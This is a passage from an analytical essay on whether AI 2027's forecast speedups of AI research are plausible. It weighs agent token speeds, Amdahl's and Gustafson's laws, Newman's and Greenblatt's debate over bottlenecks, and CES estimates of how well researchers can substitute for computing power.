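Fast modes may be a better deal than their prices suggest, because companies may charge a higher profit margin for speed. An AI company that runs its own agents pays only the cost. Even so, the prices suggest that speed beyond the standard setting is expensive, and that a company whose λ is around 0.32 would gain almost nothing by paying for it.

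Standard speeds were also well below 400 tokens a second when the forecast came out. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) lists two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 58 and 66 tokens a second, both at $15 per million output tokens. At that price, an hour of continuous output costs a little over $3, excluding any charge for the text the model reads. A mode 2.5 times as fast would reach about 150 tokens a second.

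Small models can run much faster. *What Actually Determines LLM Inference Speed in 2026?* (Narahari, 2026), an article on the website of Akash, which sells AI computing, cites tests of a model with 31 billion parameters. In August 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded 870 tokens a second on one system and 3,431 on another. Under Epoch AI's square-root rule, a model with 10 trillion parameters would be 18 times slower, producing about 190 tokens a second on the faster system. That is a long extrapolation from a rough rule, but the result is close to Dean's 230 tokens a second.

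Wafer-scale chips, which use a whole silicon wafer as one processor, offer more speed at a high price. Dean lists the current Cerebras wafer at $2 million to $3 million, with 5,800 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 but only 44 gigabytes of memory. Holding his 5-terabyte model would take 114 wafers and cost at least $230 million. A single chip he projects for 2027, priced at $600,000, could hold it with room to spare. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore expect the company to have only a small number of these specialised chips, running a smaller population of AIs at up to about 2,000 tokens a second.

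### Fast tokens and fast work

The milestone's factor of 30 applies to finished tasks, and an agent's time on a task depends on both how many tokens it needs and how quickly it produces them. At the same token speed, a model that solves a problem with a tenth of the tokens finishes in a tenth of the time.

The best available comparison with people comes from METR, a research group that times people and AI agents on the same software tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic analysed its data in early 2025 and found that AIs were roughly 5 times as fast on average. If everything an agent does sped up in proportion to its token speed, AIs that started at about 60 tokens a second would need about 360 to reach 30 times human speed, which is close to the forecast's 400.

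That comparison probably overstates the AIs' advantage, though. The people METR timed were fairly competent but new to the code, and weren't always experts in the area. When METR gave such people real problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular staff. An AI that is 5 times as fast as a newcomer may therefore be no faster than someone who knows the code, and the milestone compares it with the company's best coder. Lifland expects familiarity to matter less on longer tasks, where a newcomer has time to learn.

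Lifland's original forecast of how long AIs would take to become fast and cheap enough used speed and cost. In a December 2025 correction, he wrote that he should have used speed and copies. He now counts a tenfold increase in speed as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in copies, so 30 times as many copies at 30 times the speed are equivalent to 27,000 times as many copies at the original speed (30² × 30). This exchange rate implies a λ of 0.5. At that value, Dean's fast extreme would produce 1.4 times as much research as his slow one if experiments caused no delay.

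An agent may spend much of its time on a task waiting for other software to search files, compile code, run tests or train a model, rather than producing tokens. If compiling and testing take up 10 minutes of a task that takes a person an hour, an agent that does the rest 30 times as fast finishes only about 5 times as fast. It can work on something else while it waits, which raises its total output but doesn't finish the first task any sooner.

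Kokotajlo and Lifland leave such waits out of their figure of 30. Lifland acknowledges that compiling can slow a coder down but thinks AIs can probably work around it. For example, they could test small parts of a program separately or keep several versions ready to run, though neither would shorten a training run.

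## Does Amdahl's law cap the speedup?

The ten minutes of compiling and testing in that example limit the whole task to a sixfold speedup, however fast the agent does the rest. This is a case of Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the speedup of the whole. Some critics of AI 2027 think the law makes 25-fold or 2,000-fold speedups implausible, because parts of AI research will stay slow.

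### The part that stays slow

If one part of a process gets faster and the rest doesn't, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times as fast it becomes. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1 / (1 − p). Saylor Academy, which publishes free online courses, gives the example of a program in which 95% of the running time can be divided among processors. If it takes twenty hours on one processor, it takes at least one hour on any number of them, so the speedup can't exceed 20.

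The law comes from a 1967 paper in which Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, defended single fast processors against proposals to link many together (Amdahl, 1967). The paper contains no equations. Amdahl observed that about 40% of the instructions computers ran were housekeeping, such as managing data, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the share, but that cutting it by two-thirds was highly improbable. That left 13% to 20% of the work to run in sequence, so he put the limit at five to seven times the speed of one processor.

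Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much. AI copies could improve both, since faster copies also finish sooner the steps that aren't divided among them. His argument therefore limits the gain from adding copies much more than the gain from making them faster.

Amdahl's law also differs from the rule N^λ in that it caps the speedup. Suppose workers can divide half of a project perfectly and the other half not at all. Ten workers make the project 1.8 times as fast, a hundred make it 1.98 times as fast, and no number of workers can double the speed. Under N^λ with a λ of 0.32, a thousand workers would make it 9 times as fast, and adding more would always increase the speed.

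### If only coding gets faster

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times as fast. If coding takes half of research time, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. Making coding only 30 times as fast would give almost the same speedup, 1.94.

| Share of research time spent coding | Coding 30 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
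|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.94 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 23 | 50 | 100 |

The forecast's speedup of 5 would require coding to take up about 81% of research time, which seems too high. Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes the blog Second Thoughts, points out in *When Decades Become Days* that even software engineers spend a lot of their time on things other than writing code. He adds that automating 80% of an engineer's work wouldn't make AI research 5 times as fast, since progress also depends on chips and data.

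Most of the speedup has to come from doing research differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume this when they list gains such as concentrating chips on one project and running smaller experiments. If coding takes half of research time, faster coding alone can at most double the speed of research, so a fivefold speedup needs another factor of 2.5 from these changes.

A similar change in the work let computer scientists get past Amdahl's limit. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported that three physics simulations at Sandia National Laboratories ran 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast on 1,024 processors as on one. The serial part took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time, for which Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of only 110 to 200.

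The explanation was that people with a bigger machine run a bigger problem. They use a finer grid or more time steps, which adds to the work that processors can share, while loading the program takes as long as before. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant instead of the problem:

scaled speedup = N + (1 − N) × s′

N is the number of processors, and s′ is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine. With 1,024 processors and a serial share of 0.4%, the formula gives a speedup of 1,020.

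Shi's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (1996) argues that the two laws are identical and that people had misunderstood both. The arithmetic supports this. On a single processor, the enlarged problem would take about 1,020 times as long, but its serial part would take the same time. The serial share would therefore fall from 0.4% to 0.0004%, and Amdahl's formula with that share also gives a speedup of 1,020.

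Research isn't a fixed problem either. A company with nearly free code can run experiments it would never have paid people to program. But more work doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more progress. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a report in NASA's archive, makes the equivalent point about computing, where the work often grows faster than the size of the problem. If the work grows with the cube of the size, a thousand times the work is only enough for a problem ten times as large.

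Gustafson's result also requires the serial part to stay the same size as the problem grows. That may not hold for superhuman coders. If a person has to choose each additional experiment and interpret its results, the serial part grows along with the coding, and Amdahl's limit applies again.

### Newman's case against speedups in the thousands

In April 2025, Newman made the fullest version of the argument in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He argued that speedups above 1,000 are possible only if AI accelerates almost every detail of the work. The table shows how little can stay at human speed for each of the forecast's multipliers, even if everything else takes no time at all:

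| Milestone | Speedup | Largest share left at human speed | Out of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% | 8 hours |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4% | 96 minutes |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% | 10 minutes |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05% | Just over 1 minute |

Newman thinks AI research contains many activities that could fill those minutes. Besides designing, running and analysing experiments, people collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs, test models for safety and try them out informally. He expects the list to grow as companies train models for more fields, because fields like law and business planning may each need their own ways to generate training data and judge the results, probably with help from experts. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. For example, if a company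 has no good way to evaluate a model's answers to subjective questions, fast progress elsewhere won't quickly improve those answers.

Newman gave a numerical example in the comments, in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but hardly helps with the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast. He called the example oversimplified, because choosing experiments very well could partly make up for slow work elsewhere, but he maintained that the slowest step can still hold back a complex process.

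Another commenter suggested that Amdahl's law could favour AI. Human research may be slow mainly because people are bad at one crucial activity, and an AI that was 100 times better at it could remove the delay even if it was worse at everything else. This is arithmetically possible only if a single activity takes up most of the time. Newman doubted that AI research has such an activity, and asked what it would be.

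### Can better experiments make up for slow work?

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a simpler version of this objection, in which a task that takes 10% of researchers' time limits the speedup to 10. They answer that the time people now spend on each task doesn't determine how fast the whole process can go. They imagine an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at implementing them. If implementation takes half of researchers' time and doesn't get faster, Amdahl's law caps the speedup at 2. But if the AI chooses experiments that are each worth three times as much, progress is at least three times as fast with the same number of experiments.

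This is a good answer to any cap calculated from current time use, and such caps are common. *AI's most important number has never been measured* observes that every published estimate of how much knowledge work has to stay human comes from studies of how people spend their time now, and that none measures the minimum the work requires.

Newman replied that the example treats progress as the product of two factors, the quality of the experiments and the speed of implementing them. In a product, a large enough gain in one factor can make up for a lack of improvement in the other. He doubts that dozens of different activities combine in this way. Lifland acknowledged that this objection was more sophisticated than the one he had been addressing.

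An economic model allows for cases between these two views. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest. The tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution σ between 0 and 1, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. Under the standard formula for such combinations, if the automated tasks become free and the researchers move to the remaining ones, the speedup is at most

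(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

When σ is 0, tasks can't replace each other at all, and the cap is the one from Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, progress becomes a product like the one in Kokotajlo and Lifland's example, and the cap disappears. If half of all tasks are automated, the cap is 2 with a σ of 0 and 4 with a σ of 0.5. A speedup of 5 from automating half the tasks would need a σ of at least 0.57. The cap can also rise over time, because α depends on how advanced AI is. In this model α never reaches 1, but a rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the cap by at least 10.

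The reply about better experiments is weaker for superhuman coders, though, because they aren't necessarily good at choosing experiments. Newman thinks AIs will be able to implement experiments well before they can choose good ones. Lifland disagrees, partly because he thinks research taste is one general skill rather than a collection of separate ones.

### A worker who is faster at everything

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to the assumption that the last 10 of Newman's 200 activities stay at human speed. A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job 30 times as fast by definition. Even if the AI is no better than people at those 10 activities, and extra copies don't help, it still does them 30 times as fast. This raises the cap on the speedup from 100 to 3,000.

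The 3,000-fold speedup assumes that the other 99% of the work takes no time. If 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast, sped up that work by the maximum of 900 times, the total speedup would be about 700. Both figures are far above the 25 that AI 2027 forecasts for this milestone, so Newman's example doesn't rule out a 25-fold speedup if the AI meets the milestone's definition. Neither figure includes time spent waiting for experiments.

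Greenblatt also tested the argument on pure mathematics, which needs almost no experiments. He imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed, and expected progress to be more than 1,000 times as fast. Mathematics, like AI research, involves many different activities, but the copies could do all of them or learn to. The variety of research tasks is therefore not enough to show that AI research will be slow. Greenblatt concluded that an argument against large speedups after full automation has to rest on limited computing power.

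Newman answered that speed and numbers are little use when quality matters. A huge number of fast AIs that choose poor experiments might add nothing, and a company would still need people to choose them. Greenblatt agreed that this could happen, but not with a superhuman AI researcher, because an AI that chose experiments badly wouldn't qualify as one. One of the forecast's authors added that the AI could be somewhat worse than people at a few activities and still qualify, as long as it did the whole job 30 times as fast.

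Kokotajlo wrote in the same discussion that he agreed with Greenblatt and that the forecast already took such bottlenecks into account, though he was very uncertain. Greenblatt thought the forecast's speedups were too high and its human-only research times somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than in AI 2027, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

### What Newman withdrew

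Newman accepted the point about definitions in a second post, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean an AI that does what people with that job title do, which would leave out much of the work of producing a model. Since the intended meaning was broader, he withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once an AI reached each milestone.

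Newman still had trouble believing the very large speedups, though he allowed that this "could be a failure of my intuition". He now questioned how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks whose answers are hard to check, and whether such speedups were possible with a nearly fixed supply of chips, human data and human experts. A commenter offered him a variant of the SlowCorp comparison, with 300 mediocre researchers who think at a hundredth of the usual speed. He found this helpful, but he was worried about activities other than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data.

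That worry is hard to settle because, as far as Newman knew, nobody had published a full list of what goes into making a new model. Lifland told him the milestones cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to make AIs better at AI research. Lifland was inclined to leave out work done by other people, mainly data collection, and treat it separately.

This exception weakens Greenblatt's answer. If progress depends on data that people must produce, an AI could meet the full definition of a superhuman AI researcher and still have to wait for that data. Kokotajlo and Lifland think synthetic data, which models generate, will probably ease this problem. Greenblatt expects that AI companies ultimately won't need data from people. These predictions about how future models will learn could be wrong even if an AI meets the definition.

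### While people still direct the work

Amdahl's law applies most strongly before an AI meets the full definition, when it does some of the work very quickly and people do the rest. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives a formal model of this stage. A task consists of E decisions, and for a fraction ν (nu) of them the AI can't predict what the person in charge wants. The person has to specify those decisions, and also has to check the AI's output, correct its errors and divide the task into suitable pieces. Total human effort is

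H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms are the effort per decision spent on checking, correcting and dividing. The fraction ν has the same role as 1 − p in Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work needs human judgment, the work can go at most ten times as fast.

A better AI lowers the human effort per decision, but a task twice as large still takes twice as much human effort until all four terms reach zero. In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel, and specifying each of those takes one unit of effort. People do an average of 0.84 units of work per decision with a weaker AI and 0.36 with a much more capable one. Better accuracy or checking could not reduce this below 0.3, the effort needed to specify the novel decisions.

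These results follow almost directly from five assumptions:

- Decisions are roughly independent of each other.
- Each decision is either novel or routine, in constant proportions.
- Someone has to inspect the output in order to check it.
- People know what they want before the work starts.
- The AI doesn't learn during a task.

Liang calls the result "essentially bookkeeping" and says that the simulations illustrate the model but don't prove it. Several of the model's assumptions could fail in AI research. Automated tests can replace much human checking, and one high-level instruction can settle many smaller decisions. Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail because of learning during a task, which would shrink the share of novel decisions as the work went on.

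The model therefore describes people supervising coding agents reasonably well, since human review is already a practical limit for them. It doesn't describe a superhuman AI researcher, which can judge what to do next without a person's help. Liang also argues that discoveries build on each other in a chain, so adding agents can't speed up the most original work. But faster agents can, since an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year's chain of insights in under four days.

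### Steps that no worker can hurry

Some steps take the same time however capable the workers are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that researchers often need a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. The forecast's factor of 7 for researchers at 30 times the speed already allows for this kind of delay. Hardware can cause delays too. A commenter on Newman's first post pointed out that graphics chips, cables and network links fail during large training runs, and that technicians have to replace them.

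Other delays come from the outside world. Newman describes how Waymo, a self-driving car company, rented a parking lot in San Francisco where its empty cars gathered at night and honked at each other. He thinks the developers clearly hadn't anticipated this and found out only because they were running many cars in a real city. AI 2027 leaves almost no time for such lessons. For example, its AIs must become superhuman at business strategy with little chance to run a business.

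If steps like these make up 1% of current research time and remain necessary, the cap of 100 applies even to a superhuman AI researcher. Greenblatt's factor of 30 doesn't raise the cap, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait.

However, fast researchers may be able to choose methods that avoid the wait. One commenter pointed out that evolution takes millions of years to produce a flying animal, but engineers used a much faster method to build aeroplanes far heavier than any bird. AIs might likewise restrict themselves to small models and quick tests. That could work for many improvements to algorithms, though the benefits of some changes appear only at full scale. Amdahl's law is therefore a much better argument against a speedup of 2,000 than against one of 25, which allows up to 4% of the work to stay slow.

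### How long until the last skill arrives?

Once Newman accepted the definitions, he disagreed with the forecast mainly about how long it would take for an AI to meet them, which Greenblatt had suggested was the real dispute. A broader definition weakens the case for a cap on the speedup after the milestone, but it also makes the milestone harder to reach. Greenblatt thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to match the best human experts at basically everything except vision. Newman inferred that people would have to build something close to superhuman at everything without help from superhuman AI researchers.

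Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people alone would need to turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman AI researcher by considering several possibilities:

| What the superhuman coder lacks | Probability | Human-only time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | None |
| Skills that it can learn without more computing power than its original training used | 25% | 2 years |
| Skills that need more computing power to train | 30% | About 5 years |
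| Something that needs a scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years |

They expect the gap to be fairly small because the skills are related. Lifland argued that coding projects lasting months are also vague, with few intermediate results that are easy to check, so an AI that had learned to handle them would have much of the judgment that other research requires. He also expected its ability to plan and carry out long tasks to transfer to other fields. He acknowledged that the forecast doesn't justify this thoroughly, and said the authors hadn't got around to it.

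If Lifland is wrong and some skills lag far behind, Amdahl's law slows the AI's progress towards the milestone. In the forecast, the speedup rises steadily from 5 to 25 as the AI approaches the milestone, which gives a median of 0.3 years for the step. If the speedup instead stayed at 5 until the AI gained the last skill, four years of human research would take 0.8 years. If coding takes half of research time and nothing else gets faster, the speedup can't exceed 2, and the same research would take at least two years.

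## Can more researchers make up for a fixed supply of computing power?

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run 1,000 experiments a week. If it adds 29,000 researchers but no chips, each researcher's share falls from one experiment a week to one every 30 weeks. The new staff can plan experiments, write code and analyse results, but the company still runs only 1,000 experiments a week. It makes faster progress only if it learns more from each experiment, if smaller experiments are enough, or if some researchers can work without experiments.

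AI copies also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The paper found no public data on how large that share is at any company.

### The elasticity of substitution

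The elasticity of substitution, σ, can describe how easily labour replaces computing power or how easily one research task replaces another. If σ is 2, for example, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power leads companies to use 2% more computing power per worker. Inputs replace each other easily when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1 they are complements, so adding more of one eventually achieves almost nothing without more of the other.

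The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function uses this measure to predict output. For AI research, it is

pace of progress = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the computing power for experiments and L is research labour, both measured as multiples of their present levels. The weight a measures the importance of computing power, and ρ (rho) equals 1 − 1/σ. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a).

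If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With K fixed at 1, even unlimited labour can't multiply the pace by more than (1/a)^(−1/ρ). With equal weights, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts this cap at 2 for a ρ of −1 and 32 for a ρ of −0.2. There is no cap if ρ is zero or positive. The formula also gives the speedup from 30 or 900 times the labour, if the workers don't get in each other's way:

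| ρ | σ | 30 times the labour | 900 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 4.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 30 | No cap |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 12 | 300 | No cap |

For a σ of 0.5, the task model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gave a cap of 4 instead of 2, because its researchers could move to the tasks that AI hadn't taken over. When computing power is fixed, the scarce input is chips, and all of them are already in use, so there are no spare chips to move.

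Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speedup at between 2 and 100 times. One estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at 0.7. If AI research had the same σ, adding researchers could never make it 10 times as fast.

The cap also depends heavily on the weight a. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money well, each input's present weight equals its share of spending. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill guess that computing power makes up about two-thirds of research spending. With that weight, the cap for a ρ of −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6. Spending shares may understate the value of labour, though, because AI companies can't simply buy researchers who are much faster or much better.

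AI 2027's power law for the loss of computing power is equivalent to a ρ of 0 and a weight of 0.4 on computing power, so it puts no cap on the speedup from more labour. If the weight were two-thirds, researchers working 30 times as fast would make progress 3.1 times as fast instead of 7.7 times. The forecast is optimistic about substitution because it assumes that more labour always helps and gives computing power a smaller weight than Ho and Whitfill's guess about spending suggests.

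### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, so they looked at how far the companies responded by using more of it per worker:

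ln(research computing power per worker) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of computing power)

The estimated σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for noise in the data. This means that when wages rose 10% relative to the price of computing power, computing power per worker rose about 28%. With a σ that high, labour could replace computing power easily and there would be no cap.

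However, larger models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. They measured this number by dividing research computing power by training computing power. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with noise. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company also runs more of these experiments.

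The answer depends on whether an estimate uses the price of computing power or the price of a near-frontier experiment. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power as it got cheaper, which suggests that they could use it in place of people. But models grew faster than the price of computing power fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If companies spend a growing share of their budgets on experiments even as these get more expensive, they probably can't replace them with more researchers.

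Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data | σ with raw computing power | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies a cap on the speedup from adding researchers. With equal weights, that cap would be over 300, too high to affect most of AI 2027's speedups. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of about 0.67, so it can't rule out a σ below 1 either.

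The greatest weakness is the figure for research computing power. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't change their estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could. The ratio is uncertain even for OpenAI in 2024. In another estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used nine times as much computing power as the final training runs, though that estimate may define the categories differently.

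This assumption is a bigger problem for the second version, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Training computing power then appears on both sides of the equation, and σ depends only on how the number of employees changed with wages and prices for a given amount of training computing power. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. They also point out that adding training computing power to the equation shouldn't have changed σ if the first version were correct, so neither estimate is reliable enough to use in a forecast.

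Later work hasn't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with others, calls their earlier findings inconclusive and lists no other estimate of how well labour can replace experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but takes these values from earlier work. It also applies them to AI and human labour, and its model omits computing power for experiments.

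*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which Whitfill co-wrote, goes to the other extreme and treats computing power for experiments as the only input to better algorithms. Under that assumption, adding researchers would not speed up algorithmic progress at all. The paper makes the assumption because it is plausible and simplifies the mathematics, so the paper isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

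### Getting more out of the same chips

Forethought estimates that ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, which is higher than most estimates from other industries. The estimates from other industries come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could increase research labour by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster.

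Substitution also tends to be easier over longer periods. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has too few machines for them, but its owners can eventually redesign production to suit a larger workforce. Forethought suggests that fast AIs could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. They could also concentrate on the kinds of research that need the least computing power, such as better scaffolding. A shortage of computing power would stop them only if it prevented every way of improving AI.

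Forethought mainly argues that the caps from other industries are too low to believe. It finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up AI research less than tenfold, given how much such labour could improve experiments. This judgment is based on much the same list of improvements that Kokotajlo and Lifland used, and Forethought refers readers to their work for details, so the argument provides little independent support for their 25-fold speedup.

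Fixing bugs and stopping experiments early would have a limited benefit. If each doubled the number of useful experiments, the company would have four times as many. The people Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much improving design and implementation would help, and some expected only a small effect.

Running smaller experiments could help far more. If a test a thousandth the size of a frontier training run were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many. Choosing better experiments could also help a lot, but that depends more on the researchers' taste than on their number.

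If more efficient algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, the company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. This could help AI progress keep accelerating. It has much less effect on the progress multiplier, because human researchers would have the same efficient algorithms by the time they reached the same stage.

Forethought considers the difference between a ρ of −0.2 and a ρ of 0 minor until labour has grown by far more than a thousandfold. In AI 2027, the difference already matters when labour has grown 900-fold, because the speedup is then 10 with a ρ of −0.2 and 30 with a ρ of 0.

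### Do small experiments predict large ones?

The case against relying on small experiments is that some improvements work much better in large models. A change that saves 5% of the computing power in a small training run might save 50% in a large one. Researchers who tested it only on a small model could easily discard it.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that a few such changes may account for much of the measured progress in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that progress in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) has made small models 1.5 times as efficient each year and frontier models 2.5 times as efficient. Over five years, small models would gain roughly 8-fold and frontier models 98-fold.

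These figures show that a small test can badly underestimate an improvement. Small tests can still be useful, because researchers can try a change at several small sizes and see whether the benefit grows. Extra labour could make extrapolation from these tests more careful. But if a benefit appears only above a certain size, no amount of analysis of smaller runs will reveal it.

Forethought responds to the worry that near-frontier experiments are a bottleneck by pointing to the past ten years. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips over that period, so the world could run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

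This is a good argument against the extreme view that extra researchers add nothing, since the number of researchers grew over the same period and may have made up for the loss. It is weaker evidence about the leading companies, which may have kept enough chips for the experiments they needed. If OpenAI's experiments did use nine times as much computing power as its final training runs in 2024, the company could have run 900 experiments, each a hundredth of the size of those runs.

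### SlowCorp's idle chips

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, written mostly by Greenblatt with help from Lifland, uses how badly SlowCorp would do to infer how much AutomatedCorp would gain. SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp have the same total computing power but very different amounts per person. SlowCorp has to use all of it in a week, which works out at about 650,000 H100s for each of its 800 employees. NormalCorp has 2,500 per employee and AutomatedCorp has one. SlowCorp probably couldn't write code fast enough to keep its chips busy, while AutomatedCorp's researchers would have to wait for chips.

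Greenblatt assumes that algorithms have improved so much that training a model about as capable as GPT-4 takes 15,000 hours on one H100. He also assumes that a fifth of AutomatedCorp's computing power runs the researchers themselves. If all the rest went to experiments, each researcher could train about 23 such models in 50 years, or about one every two years.

The CES formula shows how much this difference could matter. Using the post's own allowance for crowding and ignoring differences in quality, SlowCorp has about a 160th of NormalCorp's labour, and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times as much. With equal weights, the formula gives these results:

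| ρ | SlowCorp's progress relative to NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp's progress relative to NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/13 | 13 times |
| −0.2 | 1/23 | 7 times |
| −0.4 | 1/39 | 4 times |
| −1 | 1/81 | 2 times |

Every row of the table is consistent with the post's guess that SlowCorp would make at most a tenth of NormalCorp's progress, but AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp ranges from 13 times down to 2. The jump from SlowCorp to NormalCorp is the same size as the jump from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp only when ρ is 0, so someone can, without contradiction, expect SlowCorp to do terribly and AutomatedCorp to do only a little better than NormalCorp.

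Greenblatt answers by imagining aliens who have as much computing power as we do, but who think 50 times more slowly and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. These aliens could also worry that faster and better researchers would hardly help, but they would be wrong. He argues that unless we have a specific reason to think labour stops helping at around the human level, we should expect the jump from human to AI researchers to speed up research about as much as the jump from the aliens to us.

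The aliens would have more chips than they could use, whereas one of Forethought's interviewees described a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. That backlog makes it more likely that a human company is already near the point where chips are the main constraint. It doesn't show how quickly the benefit of extra labour fades after that point, which depends on ρ.

*Slow corporations* also lists several reasons the comparison may be unfair to SlowCorp. A week is awkwardly short for starting a project, so the post suggests giving people two. SlowCorp loses all its above-median researchers, and losing a few exceptional people may hurt more than gaining thousands of them helps. Readers are also supposed to ignore the difficulty of fitting a long training run into a week. Anyone who can't will think SlowCorp is worse off than it is meant to be, and so expect too much from AutomatedCorp.

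### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of historical data will add little, and their own estimates illustrate the problem. Their central estimates are that doubling research effort doubles software efficiency about 1.9 times for language models and 1.3 times for computer vision. Any figure above 1 would allow progress to keep accelerating without more chips. But if computing power has a weight of two-thirds in research effort and stays fixed, extra labour has only a third of the effect, and both figures fall below 1.

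One proposed experiment would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare the improvements they find. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies could do this at full scale, because it takes as much computing power as training a frontier model.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and computing power across teams, and using AI labour instead of human labour to make this cheaper. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

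The managers' answers would help separate crowding from the shortage of chips, because doubling both inputs leaves the computing power per researcher unchanged. They would be much less useful for estimating the cap. With equal weights and no crowding, doubling the researchers raises the pace by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 40% if ρ is −0.2, a difference too small for any manager to notice. With 100 times the labour, the speedups are 10 and 6, and an experiment with AI agents might detect that difference.

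## Does the history of adding programmers to software projects apply to AI copies?

Even if a company has plenty of chips, its workers could get in each other's way. Software managers have dealt with this problem for decades, and the best-known lesson is Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

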